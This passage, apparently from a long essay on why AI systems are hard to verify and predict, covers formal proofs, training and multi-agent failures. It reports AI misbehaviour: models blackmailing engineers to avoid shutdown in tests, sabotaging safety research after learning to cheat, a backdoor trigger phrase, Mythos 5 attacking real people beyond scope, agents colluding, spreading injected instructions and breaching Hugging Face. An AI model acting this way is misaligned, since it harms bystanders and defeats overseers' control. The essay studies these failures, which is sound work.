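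OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the method's median error as a factor of 1.5 across several releases. Among categories whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted a rise or a fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search.

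A change in users' behaviour seems to have caused little of that error. When Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error, they found that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated software and the real service. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for one release in a series, but a new kind of product could cause a much larger change in what people ask for.

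A model may also recognise a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Replayed conversations reduce this problem. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of them as tests, which is close to the rate for real conversations, compared with at least 98.9% of the material in traditional evaluations.

Replaying conversations does not remove the basic limit on measuring rare events. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends deliberate attempts to provoke rarer failures. Such attempts can find failures that random sampling would miss. However, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that they reveal how a model fails without showing how likely it is to fail.

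### What a formal proof covers

A proof can cover situations that no tester has tried. Engineers write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do. They then prove that the program meets it for every possible input, and software called a proof assistant checks each step.

One example is a program that controls two traffic lights at a crossroads. Both lights start red. The program changes one light at a time and turns a light green only if the other is red. At least one light is red at the start, and no permitted change can alter that. This holds after any number of changes, so nobody has to test the endless possible sequences.

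The proof applies to a mathematical model in which the lamps always match the program's output. If a short circuit lights both green lamps, the theorem is still correct but the cars may collide. The specification also doesn't require that traffic ever move, so a program that keeps both lights red for ever would satisfy it.

An outdated assumption can cause the same problem in a real system. Even a sound proof that the guidance software worked at Ariane 4's speeds would not have kept the faster Ariane 5 from breaking up.

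Littlewood and Strigini expected better tools to reduce errors in proofs, but they considered the gap between the model and the real world a more fundamental problem. A bridge builder can allow for such gaps by making the bridge stronger than the calculations require. Software has no general equivalent, because it usually fails from a particular combination of events rather than from too much load. They thought proof might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem that qualified.

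### What AI has changed

For decades, cost was the main obstacle to proof. According to *Prediction* (2025), an essay on the future of formal verification, researchers had verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and cryptographic protocols. But engineers in industry seldom used formal verification, even for medical devices and aircraft.

AI models have made proofs much easier to write. They suit the task because a proof assistant will reject every faulty proof they propose, so nobody has to trust the models. Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, reports that a coding agent using Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 318 theorems in a project where earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, describes agents that also choose what to verify and write the specifications. Across three existing programs, these agents produced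 more than 1,200 checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

Agents have also helped verify whole systems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes their work on xv6, a small operating system kernel whose verification took 1.6 million lines of specifications and proofs. People do not need to read most of those lines, because the proof of the main theorem fails if an agent writes a specification for one part that conflicts with another part. The people in charge still have to check that the main theorem states the property they want and rests on acceptable assumptions.

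That check matters more as proofs take less work to produce. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Derek Jones (2026) warns that a model may replace a statement with one that is easier to prove but means something different. The proof assistant will accept the result because it checks only whether the proof establishes the new statement.

A verified program can still fail in a part that the proof does not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. This exposed a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software that every program written in the Lean language depends on. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct. Another bug, in code that had no specification, let an attacker make the program unavailable.

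### Why an assistant is hard to specify

The specification for a kernel can list each operation and its permitted effects. A general-purpose AI assistant accepts almost any request, and no comparable list defines what it means for the assistant to behave as intended. Engineers know every number in a trained model, which gives them an exact mathematical description of it, but they have no equally exact description of good behaviour.

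Good behaviour is hard to specify partly because the right answer can depend on facts outside the conversation. A locksmith and a burglar might send the same question about opening a lock, and an AI following a rule based only on the text must refuse both or help both. Developers could replace "good behaviour" with something measurable, such as the approval of an AI grader, but a proof would then guarantee only that approval, even where the grader is wrong.

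Engineers can prove narrower claims about the software around a model. Suppose an agent can make payments only through a program that blocks any transfer above £100 unless a person approves it. Engineers could prove, without understanding the model, that the program blocks every unapproved transfer above £100, whatever the model produces. But this proof would not rule out fifty unapproved payments of £99, because each is below the limit.

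## Systems produced by search and training

Engineers can prove that a payment program blocks large transfers because people wrote its rules and can read them. The AI model that submits the transfer requests was produced by an automatic training procedure and has no such rules. When Mars Polar Lander crashed, the problem was how its parts interacted, though somebody had understood each one. A system produced by search or training may contain parts that nobody has ever understood.

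### A circuit without a designer

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how a computer produced an electronic circuit by a process modelled on natural selection. The circuit had to distinguish two tones by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections software can change, and let the computer use a corner of 10 by 10 cells. A string of 1,800 bits described each possible circuit, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible circuits.

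An engineer would normally time the incoming tone against a clock, but this circuit had no clock. A signal passed through a cell in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones the circuit had to measure. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The computer began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two frequencies. It then copied the best circuit unchanged into the next generation and filled the other 49 places by combining and slightly altering the strings of circuits that had scored well. Over two to three weeks, the computer ran 5,000 generations and tested at most 250,000 circuits. By the end, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

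Thompson did have to design the scoring. An earlier version failed because it checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements. In the later version, a circuit that passed its input straight through could earn a few points from a quirk of the measuring equipment. The search would have settled on these useless circuits, so he adjusted the formula to give them zero.

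Thompson then tried to find out how the finished circuit worked. He traced the wires and found that only about half the cells had any path to the output. He also froze cells at constant values, keeping each change only if the circuit still performed as well. He could freeze all but 32 of the 100 cells. Some of those 32 had no path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he froze them. Freezing one of them disrupted the circuit severely, even though that cell's result was not sent anywhere. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish which.

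The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked across the 10-degree range of temperatures that the laboratory had happened to pass through during the search, but its output began to flicker when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows. On a different corner of the same chip, the circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the final population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored full performance. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on several chips at once, at different temperatures and voltages, so that only robust designs would score well.

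People do not design circuits like this because they would have to consider the physics of every piece of metal and silicon at every stage. Instead, as Thompson describes, they divide the system into parts they can understand, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at larger scales. Herbert Simon's modules are therefore partly a product of the designer's limits. The search had no such limits, and its scoring did not reward circuits for being easy to understand. An engineer can usually trust a conventional circuit's wiring diagram because the circuit's designers worked to exclude every effect the diagram leaves out.

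### How training works

The main things engineers choose when they train an AI model are its architecture, its training data and its objective. The architecture is the arithmetic the model performs and the number of adjustable values, or weights, in it. The objective is a formula that scores the model's output. A program called an optimiser then sets the weights.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. Its only training example has an input of 2 and a correct output of 6. If w starts at 1, the model's output is 2 and its squared error is 16. The optimiser calculates how fast the error E would change as w changes, and then applies the rule

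w ← w − η × dE/dw

where η is a small number that sets the size of each step. Here the slope dE/dw is −16. With η at 0.1, w rises to 2.6 and the error falls to 0.64. Another step takes w to 2.92 and the error to about 0.03. The weight soon settles near 3, although nobody wrote a rule that says "multiply by three".

A large language model has billions of weights, and its developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. If it gives the correct fragment a probability of p, the penalty is −ln p, which is 2.3 when p is 10% and 0.69 when p is 50%. The optimiser changes every weight slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this with more text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations with a helpful assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model produces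 its own answers or carries out tasks, a person or program scores the results, and the optimiser makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The training data never fully determine what the model will do on every input. Suppose the training examples say that an input of 0 should give 0 and an input of 1 should give 1. The rules y = x and y = x² both fit perfectly, but for an input of 10 the first gives 10 and the second gives 100. Which rule the model learns depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the path the optimiser takes. Engineers who look only at the score on these examples cannot tell which rule they have. Even if they can inspect every weight, they mostly have to run the model to learn its answer, so its behaviour is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

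For a time, researchers disagreed about whether training also makes abilities appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported tasks on which small models scored close to zero and larger ones abruptly did well. The following year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps resulted from how the tasks were scored. A model that gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right half the time will get the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 90% per digit, the figure is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore produce a sudden rise in the score. This made the jumps less mysterious, but a user who needs the whole answer to be right will still see a sudden change.

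### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on subjects the training did not cover. Jan Betley and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025; later version in *Nature*, 2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. The examples did not discuss ethics, politics or the place of AI in the world.

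The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they went against what its developers intended. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 6% on a larger set of questions fixed in advance, which is a fairer guide to how often the problem appears because the researchers had picked the first eight. The *Nature* version reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

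Two control experiments narrow down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study of the effect, reports that it did not arise when the examples contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code that the user had requested for a class on computer security. The flaws in the requested code were the same as in the original examples, so insecure code alone cannot explain the effect. The difference was that the assistant had been open with the users who asked for flawed code and had quietly harmed the others.

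Betley and colleagues also compared the model trained on insecure code with one trained to comply with harmful requests. The second model complied readily but seldom gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, so its misaligned answers were not simply the result of a general willingness to comply with them. In another version of the training data, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a particular phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers almost only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have thought the model was fine.

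Researchers in the field had not expected this. Before publishing, the team asked researchers to rate how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experiments and results. The list included the real results, which the researchers rated as highly surprising.

One of several explanations came from a team at OpenAI led by Miles Wang, which examined the internal activity of affected models and found a pattern linked to morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. A model's answers got worse when the team strengthened this pattern and better when they weakened it. On this account, a model learns many kinds of character from the fiction, news and argument it is trained on, and the insecure code makes one kind more likely whatever the subject. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the damage.

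*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that narrow training weakens a model's existing alignment. The two accounts overlap, since a model that loses its training as a well-behaved assistant must revert to some other behavior. But weakened alignment cannot be the whole explanation, because narrow training on secure code did not have the same effect. Betley and colleagues also found misaligned answers after fine-tuning a version of Alibaba's Qwen that had only been through pretraining and so had little alignment to lose.

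Training can teach a similar lesson by accident, without a dataset of thousands of hidden security flaws. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage safety research in a separate test, in about 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training in conversations made it behave well in conversations but not in tasks where it used software tools. The best remedy, which resembled Betley's educational control, was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model then cheated just as much, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

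### When good training spreads

Training can also spread good behaviour widely, though the results depend heavily on the examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which, in fictional test scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's work or framed someone for a crime. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which did such things in an average of 22% of trials across three tests.

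The researchers tried the obvious remedy of training on scenarios like the test. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to misbehave. This lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values as it declined, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on almost three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

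A much smaller set of examples, less similar to the test, also brought the rate to about 1%, and the resulting model did better in a broader audit. In these "difficult advice" conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which had no goal at stake and no tools to use, gave careful advice. The set contained one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like scenarios. An AI model had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. This step made most of the difference; without it, the rate was 19%.

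The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved admirably. In another set of experiments, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations also helped a little, even though the tools were of no use for the task.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original fault came from a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations without tools, so the model learned little from it about how to act when working alone with access to someone's email. They suggest that in such a situation the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. Misbehaviour was much more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.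 Wang and colleagues also traced misaligned answers to characters from the pretraining text, so two quite different problems seem to have a common origin.

Training directly on the test also deprived developers of a warning sign, because it reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations very unlike those scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

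Lindsey (2026) is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote in December, seven months after the training study, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His update summarises experience at Anthropic, not an experiment, but it covers newer models and a wider range of attempts. His view also fits the weaker results in *Teaching Claude Why*, where 10,000 good examples of almost exactly the right situation barely helped.

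Training on the insecure code had broad effects and training on the refusals did not, and nobody could have predicted this by reading the two sets of examples. Developers can test different training methods and keep the ones that work. Kutasov and colleagues do this, but say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, which limits their ability to predict what will happen in new settings.

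### What caused a real incident

In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people who were not involved in the test, although no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

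The simplest explanation is that a model in a test may mistakenly conclude that the people it encounters are simulated too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by replaying the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its stated reasons did not support that conclusion.

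The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, so a mistaken belief cannot be the main cause. The model could judge correctly when asked, but that judgement did not control what it did in the middle of a task. MacDiarmid's team and Kutasov's team found the same gap between conversation and action.

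Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in models from other companies, though it was especially prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Otherwise, testers would excuse the model even when it had little reason to think the situation was simulated.

Anthropic reached a compatible conclusion in a separate review of cybersecurity incidents, where it identified two recurring problems. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic had described milder forms of both in documents published with earlier models, so this kind of failure was familiar even though nobody had predicted these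 cases.

### Consistent errors and inconsistent ones

Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in most of AISI's runs. That variation raises the question of whether such failures come from a model that steadily pursues the wrong goal or from one that behaves erratically. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tries to measure the difference by dividing a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. One model answers 110 every time, so its squared error is 100 and all of it is bias. Another answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Its average squared error is also 100, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error is variance. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance the model's error-incoherence,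 which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

The study applied versions of this measure to exam questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance, even among tasks of similar difficulty. Larger models tended to be more consistent on easy tasks, but on hard ones their errors were often as erratic as those of smaller models, or more so. In an artificial task where small models learned to imitate an optimiser step by step, bias shrank faster than variance as the models grew, and variance came to account for most of the error.

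*The Hot Mess of AI* compares failures of this kind to industrial accidents. In one of its imagined cases, an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The AI had no hidden plan to cause the disaster. The comparison is loose, because accidents such as Three Mile Island came from several parts interacting, whereas the study measures how much a single model varies from one run to the next.

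The distinction still has practical value because redundancy reduces error from variance but not from bias. If the erratic model answers the question ten times independently, the average of its answers has an expected squared error of 10 instead of 100. The biased model's average is as wrong as any single answer, for the same reason that a third pump does not help when a power cut stops all three. Averaging is possible only for answers, though, and not for actions an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

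One objection is that incoherence is measured as variance's share of the error, which can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a model's squared bias is 90 and its variance is 10, and a better model reduces both to 5. The error falls from 100 to 10, but the incoherence rises from 10% to 50%. A rising share may therefore mean only that developers have removed systematic mistakes faster than random ones.

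The measure can also make purposeful behaviour look random. If an unauthorised action counts as 1 and a clean run as 0, nine bad runs out of 43 give an average error of 0.21. Squared bias accounts for 0.04 and variance for 0.17, so by this measure about 79% of the error is incoherence. Yet the model may have pursued its task methodically in each of the nine runs. Any behaviour that appears in a minority of runs will count as mostly variance, including the pursuit of a harmful goal that only certain circumstances bring out. The study gives good reason to expect erratic failures in long tasks, but much weaker evidence that models will seldom pursue a wrong goal.

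### What interpretability can explain

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Unlike Thompson, who could not measure every signal inside his chip, they can read every number in a trained model at every step, change any of them, and run the model again. Their difficulty is in working out what the numbers mean.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activations that represented Texas before the model produced the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with the corresponding activations for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model was using the state as an intermediate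 step. But the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since improved a "lens" that translates the activations at a given layer into words for the concepts the model represents there. The new lens filters out noisy data that had made earlier readings less clear, and in their tests it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They present the result as preliminary.

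Interpretability has already exposed a problem that ordinary testing missed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team found the pattern of activity associated with that recognition and subtracted it while the model was running. With the pattern weakened, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The paper acknowledges that the subtraction only partly solved the problem, so 8% is not a precise measure of what the model would do outside a test.

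AI researchers can now often learn more from an incident than the staff at Delos learned from the robot snake. They can look for the concepts that were active when a model acted, change them, and see whether the behaviour changes. They are still far from a complete explanation. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page of its interpretability research, said of large language models in late 2025 that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

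The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved away from trying to explain everything. Google DeepMind's researchers turned from ambitious reverse engineering to practical problems whose solutions they could test. Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how they produce behaviour. The team now spends more time finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down.

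The need for such detection is growing because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Without writing out its reasoning, Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models could. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

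Researchers who fully understood why a model gave a certain answer would still have to find the inputs that make it behave differently. The backdoored model in Betley's experiment would show nothing unusual until somebody typed the trigger phrase. Interpretability methods might reveal that the model responds to a hidden signal, but researchers would have to look for it, and no current method lists every such signal in a large model.

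### Systems designed by other computers

The optimiser has always set a model's weights, but until recently people made nearly all the other design choices, such as which data to use and how to score the results. Computers now do part of this design work at AI companies.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to correct faults in other models. They built the agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned each one a known fault to correct, such as deception or excessive flattery. The agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and the data for it, trained the model for about half an hour, and used the scores on safety tests to improve its method. Across ten kinds of fault, the best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents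 the researchers' ideas at the start did not improve the results.

The agents' methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which suggests that the agents had learned more than how to pass one test. But the experiment covered only faults researchers could already measure. A score guided the agents much as one guided Thompson's search, and Thompson had to change his formula after noticing that useless circuits could earn points. Researchers would have no sound score to give the agents for a fault that lacks a good test.

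Most AI-designed work is more ordinary. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, including the software that trains and tests new models. This code is much easier to inspect than a trained model, but a company loses that benefit if AI writes it faster than engineers can read it.

Google DeepMind published figures on this in October 2026, which the news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. The company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. The following month, though, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, named AI's help in building its successors as a major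 factor in the company's recent gains.

The 88% figure covers very different amounts of human involvement. An engineer may rewrite half of a change or send one message correcting the agent's plan, and both count as steering. To learn how much of its software somebody still understands, a company would need a different measure, such as how well engineers can explain a random sample of recent changes without help from the AI that wrote them.

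## What happens when AI agents interact

Engineers who fully understood one AI model would still have to work out how it behaves when it interacts with other models. Developers mostly test agents one at a time, and a group of agents can cause harm even if each one passes its tests alone.

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the possible failures by the agents' incentives. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that people want to compete can collude. Seven factors make these failures more likely:

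- some agents know things that others do not
- the network connecting the agents spreads trouble
- competition favours harmful traits
- feedback makes the group unstable
- agents cannot make promises that others trust
- a group gains abilities or goals that none of its members has
- attackers have more ways in

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) warned in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that AI evaluation focused almost entirely on single models. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 safety tests for agents in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and argued that single-agent tests cannot predict collusion or cascading failures. They did not test that claim directly, but they did run 12 models on four tests to check whether safety tests agree with one another. The four tests covered harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data, and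 agents that break rules to reach a goal.

Their measure of agreement, Kendall's W, is 1 if all the tests rank the models in the same order. Four random rankings would score 0.25 on average, and the real ones scored 0.10. For four rankings without ties, the average correlation between two of them is

(4W − 1)/3 = (0.4 − 1)/3 = −0.2

A model that ranked high on one test was slightly more likely to rank low on another, though a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance. Some disagreement is natural because the tests measure different things, but developers cannot take a good result on one test as a sign of general safety, even for an agent working alone.

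### Errors passed from agent to agent

Suppose ten agents work on a report in sequence, and each independently has a 2% chance of introducing a mistake that the others do not notice. The chance that the final report is free of mistakes is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so almost one report in five contains a mistake even though each agent is 98% reliable.

Agents can also lose instructions when they hand over work. A shop might tell its first agent to refund customers but to ask a person before paying more than £50. If that agent passes on only "refund the customer", the second agent can follow its instructions and still pay out £500 without asking. The programmers of Mars Polar Lander similarly missed the rule about early sensor data because someone left it out of their requirements. Li and colleagues describe a related fault within a single agent. When its working memory fills up, software shortens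 the record of the task and can drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting".

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a study by researchers at Google, MIT and elsewhere, compared a single AI agent with four kinds of team on four sets of tasks. The tests used three families of models and covered 180 combinations, all with standardised tools and limits on the amount of text. By the study's measure, teams whose members worked without communicating amplified errors 17.2 times compared with the single agent, while teams with a coordinating agent amplified them 4.4 times.

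The results also depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, a team with a coordinator scored 80.9% higher than the single agent. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team scored 39–70% lower. These results show that developers cannot work out a team's reliability from one member's, and that a design that helps with one task can hurt with another. The experiment measured success at tasks, so it does not show how often the teams' errors would do harm.

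### Weaknesses that many agents share

Different models often make the same mistakes, and copies of one model share even more of them. Shared mistakes may not change the average loss, but they can make the worst case much worse.

Suppose 100 companies use agents to pay invoices, and each agent has a 5% chance of paying a given fake invoice. If the agents fail independently and all receive the same fake, about five of them will pay it, and almost never more than 15. If the companies all use the same model with the same instructions, the agents may all pay the same fakes, so that 95% of fakes are paid by no agent and 5% are paid by every agent. The average is still five payments per fake, but a bank that could cover five bad payments may be unable to cover 100 at once. No company could detect this risk by testing only its own agent, because that agent's failure rate is 5% in both cases.

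An attacker who compromises one agent can sometimes use it to reach others. Li and colleagues describe cross-agent injection, in which a compromised agent puts malicious instructions into messages that other agents read. An agent that screens strangers' emails carefully may trust a message from a colleague's agent, so an attacker can use a company's most exposed agent to compromise the others.

### Feedback through prices and shared files

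Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages, for example by reacting to the same prices. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. Once a day, the first seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, slightly undercutting it, and the second seller's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own a copy and charged more so that it would have a margin if it had to buy the first seller's copy to fill an order.

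Each rule is sensible alone. If the other seller's price stays at $40, the first rule gives a price of $39.93 and the second gives $50.82, and neither price changes after that. Together, the rules multiply both prices every day by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $40 book costs about $24 million after 56 days. The real price reached $23,698,655.93 before somebody stepped in.

Prices rise without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and fall towards zero if it is below 1. Neither seller can calculate the product without knowing the other's rule. But either seller could have prevented the spiral by setting a maximum price, without knowing anything about the other.

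A modern AI agent would probably notice a textbook priced at $23 million, but it might miss a slower rise. If the two sellers' price multipliers had a product of 1.005, prices would rise by only half a percent a day but would double in about 139 days. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash was part of a faster loop of the same kind, because it responded to trading volume that its own sales had helped to create.

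Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, looked for such loops in an imagined electricity grid where AI agents trade power. One of the possible patterns they identified was herding, in which many agents do the same thing at once. If 100,000 homes had agents that each charged a 5-kilowatt battery whenever electricity was cheap, a drop in price would add 500 megawatts of demand, as much as the change in renewable output that helped start the Iberian blackout. The price would then jump, all the agents would stop charging, and the cycle could begin again. A single such agent would save its owner money and slightly steady the grid. Darius and colleagues based their scenarios on existing research, so the scenarios show how herding could happen but not how likely it is.

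Shared files can create loops too. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) mentions Wikipedia bots that kept making competing edits to the same pages. Agents that share notes could also turn a guess into an accepted fact. For example, one agent writes that a supplier has probably closed, a second copies this without the "probably", and the first reads the second's note as confirmation.

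### Coordination that nobody planned

Two competing sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Suppose each seller decides every week how many units to bring to market, the units cost nothing to make, and the price in pounds is 120 minus the total number of units.

| First seller's units | Second seller's units | Price | First seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | £40 | £1,600 |
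| 30 | 30 | £60 | £1,800 |
| 45 | 30 | £45 | £2,025 |

In ordinary competition, each seller brings 40 units, because neither can earn more by changing only its own quantity. If both cut back to 30, both earn more and customers pay 50% more per unit. A seller that then brings 45 units earns an extra £225 that week. But if its rival responds by returning to 40 units, both end up back in ordinary competition, and the first seller earns £200 a week less than when both brought 30. After two such weeks, it has lost more than it gained. An agent that only tries to maximise its profit can learn this by trial and error and settle on 30 units.

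Testing one agent against a rival that always brings 30 units would not reveal the problem, because the agent would bring 45, which looks like healthy competition. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) call this type of failure agentic alignment drift, in which agents that behave well individually settle into collusion that audits of single agents miss. Their paper is theoretical, but a companion paper tested the idea in a simulated market much like the one in the table.

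The companion experiment used six combinations of models, including pairs from different companies, and ran 90 simulations under each of three sets of rules. With only the market's own incentives, severe collusion appeared in 50% of runs. Adding a written ban on collusion to the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. When a separate program watched for signs of collusion and applied penalties announced in advance, the rate fell to 5.6%. The team was testing its own proposal in an artificial market, so the improvement may be smaller in real markets. The failure of the written ban is still a warning for developers who rely on instructions to each agent.

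Groups can also develop preferences that their members lack. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied groups of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, randomly paired agents each picked a name from a list and earned a reward if their choices matched. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds and did not know they belonged to a larger group, but whole groups still settled on a single name. For some lists, agents choosing for the first time showed no preference between the names, yet the groups kept settling on the same one. The choice of name did no harm, but a developer could not have predicted it by questioning the agents individually.

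### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal evaluations of new models, AI agents coordinated in a way nobody had designed and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes failures by both the company and its models.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to the agents' communication but decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after the agents' activity caused an outage. The people leading the response did not know about the agents' communication channel or understand why it mattered. They fixed the faults they had found and let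 the evaluations resume, and the breach followed within days. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

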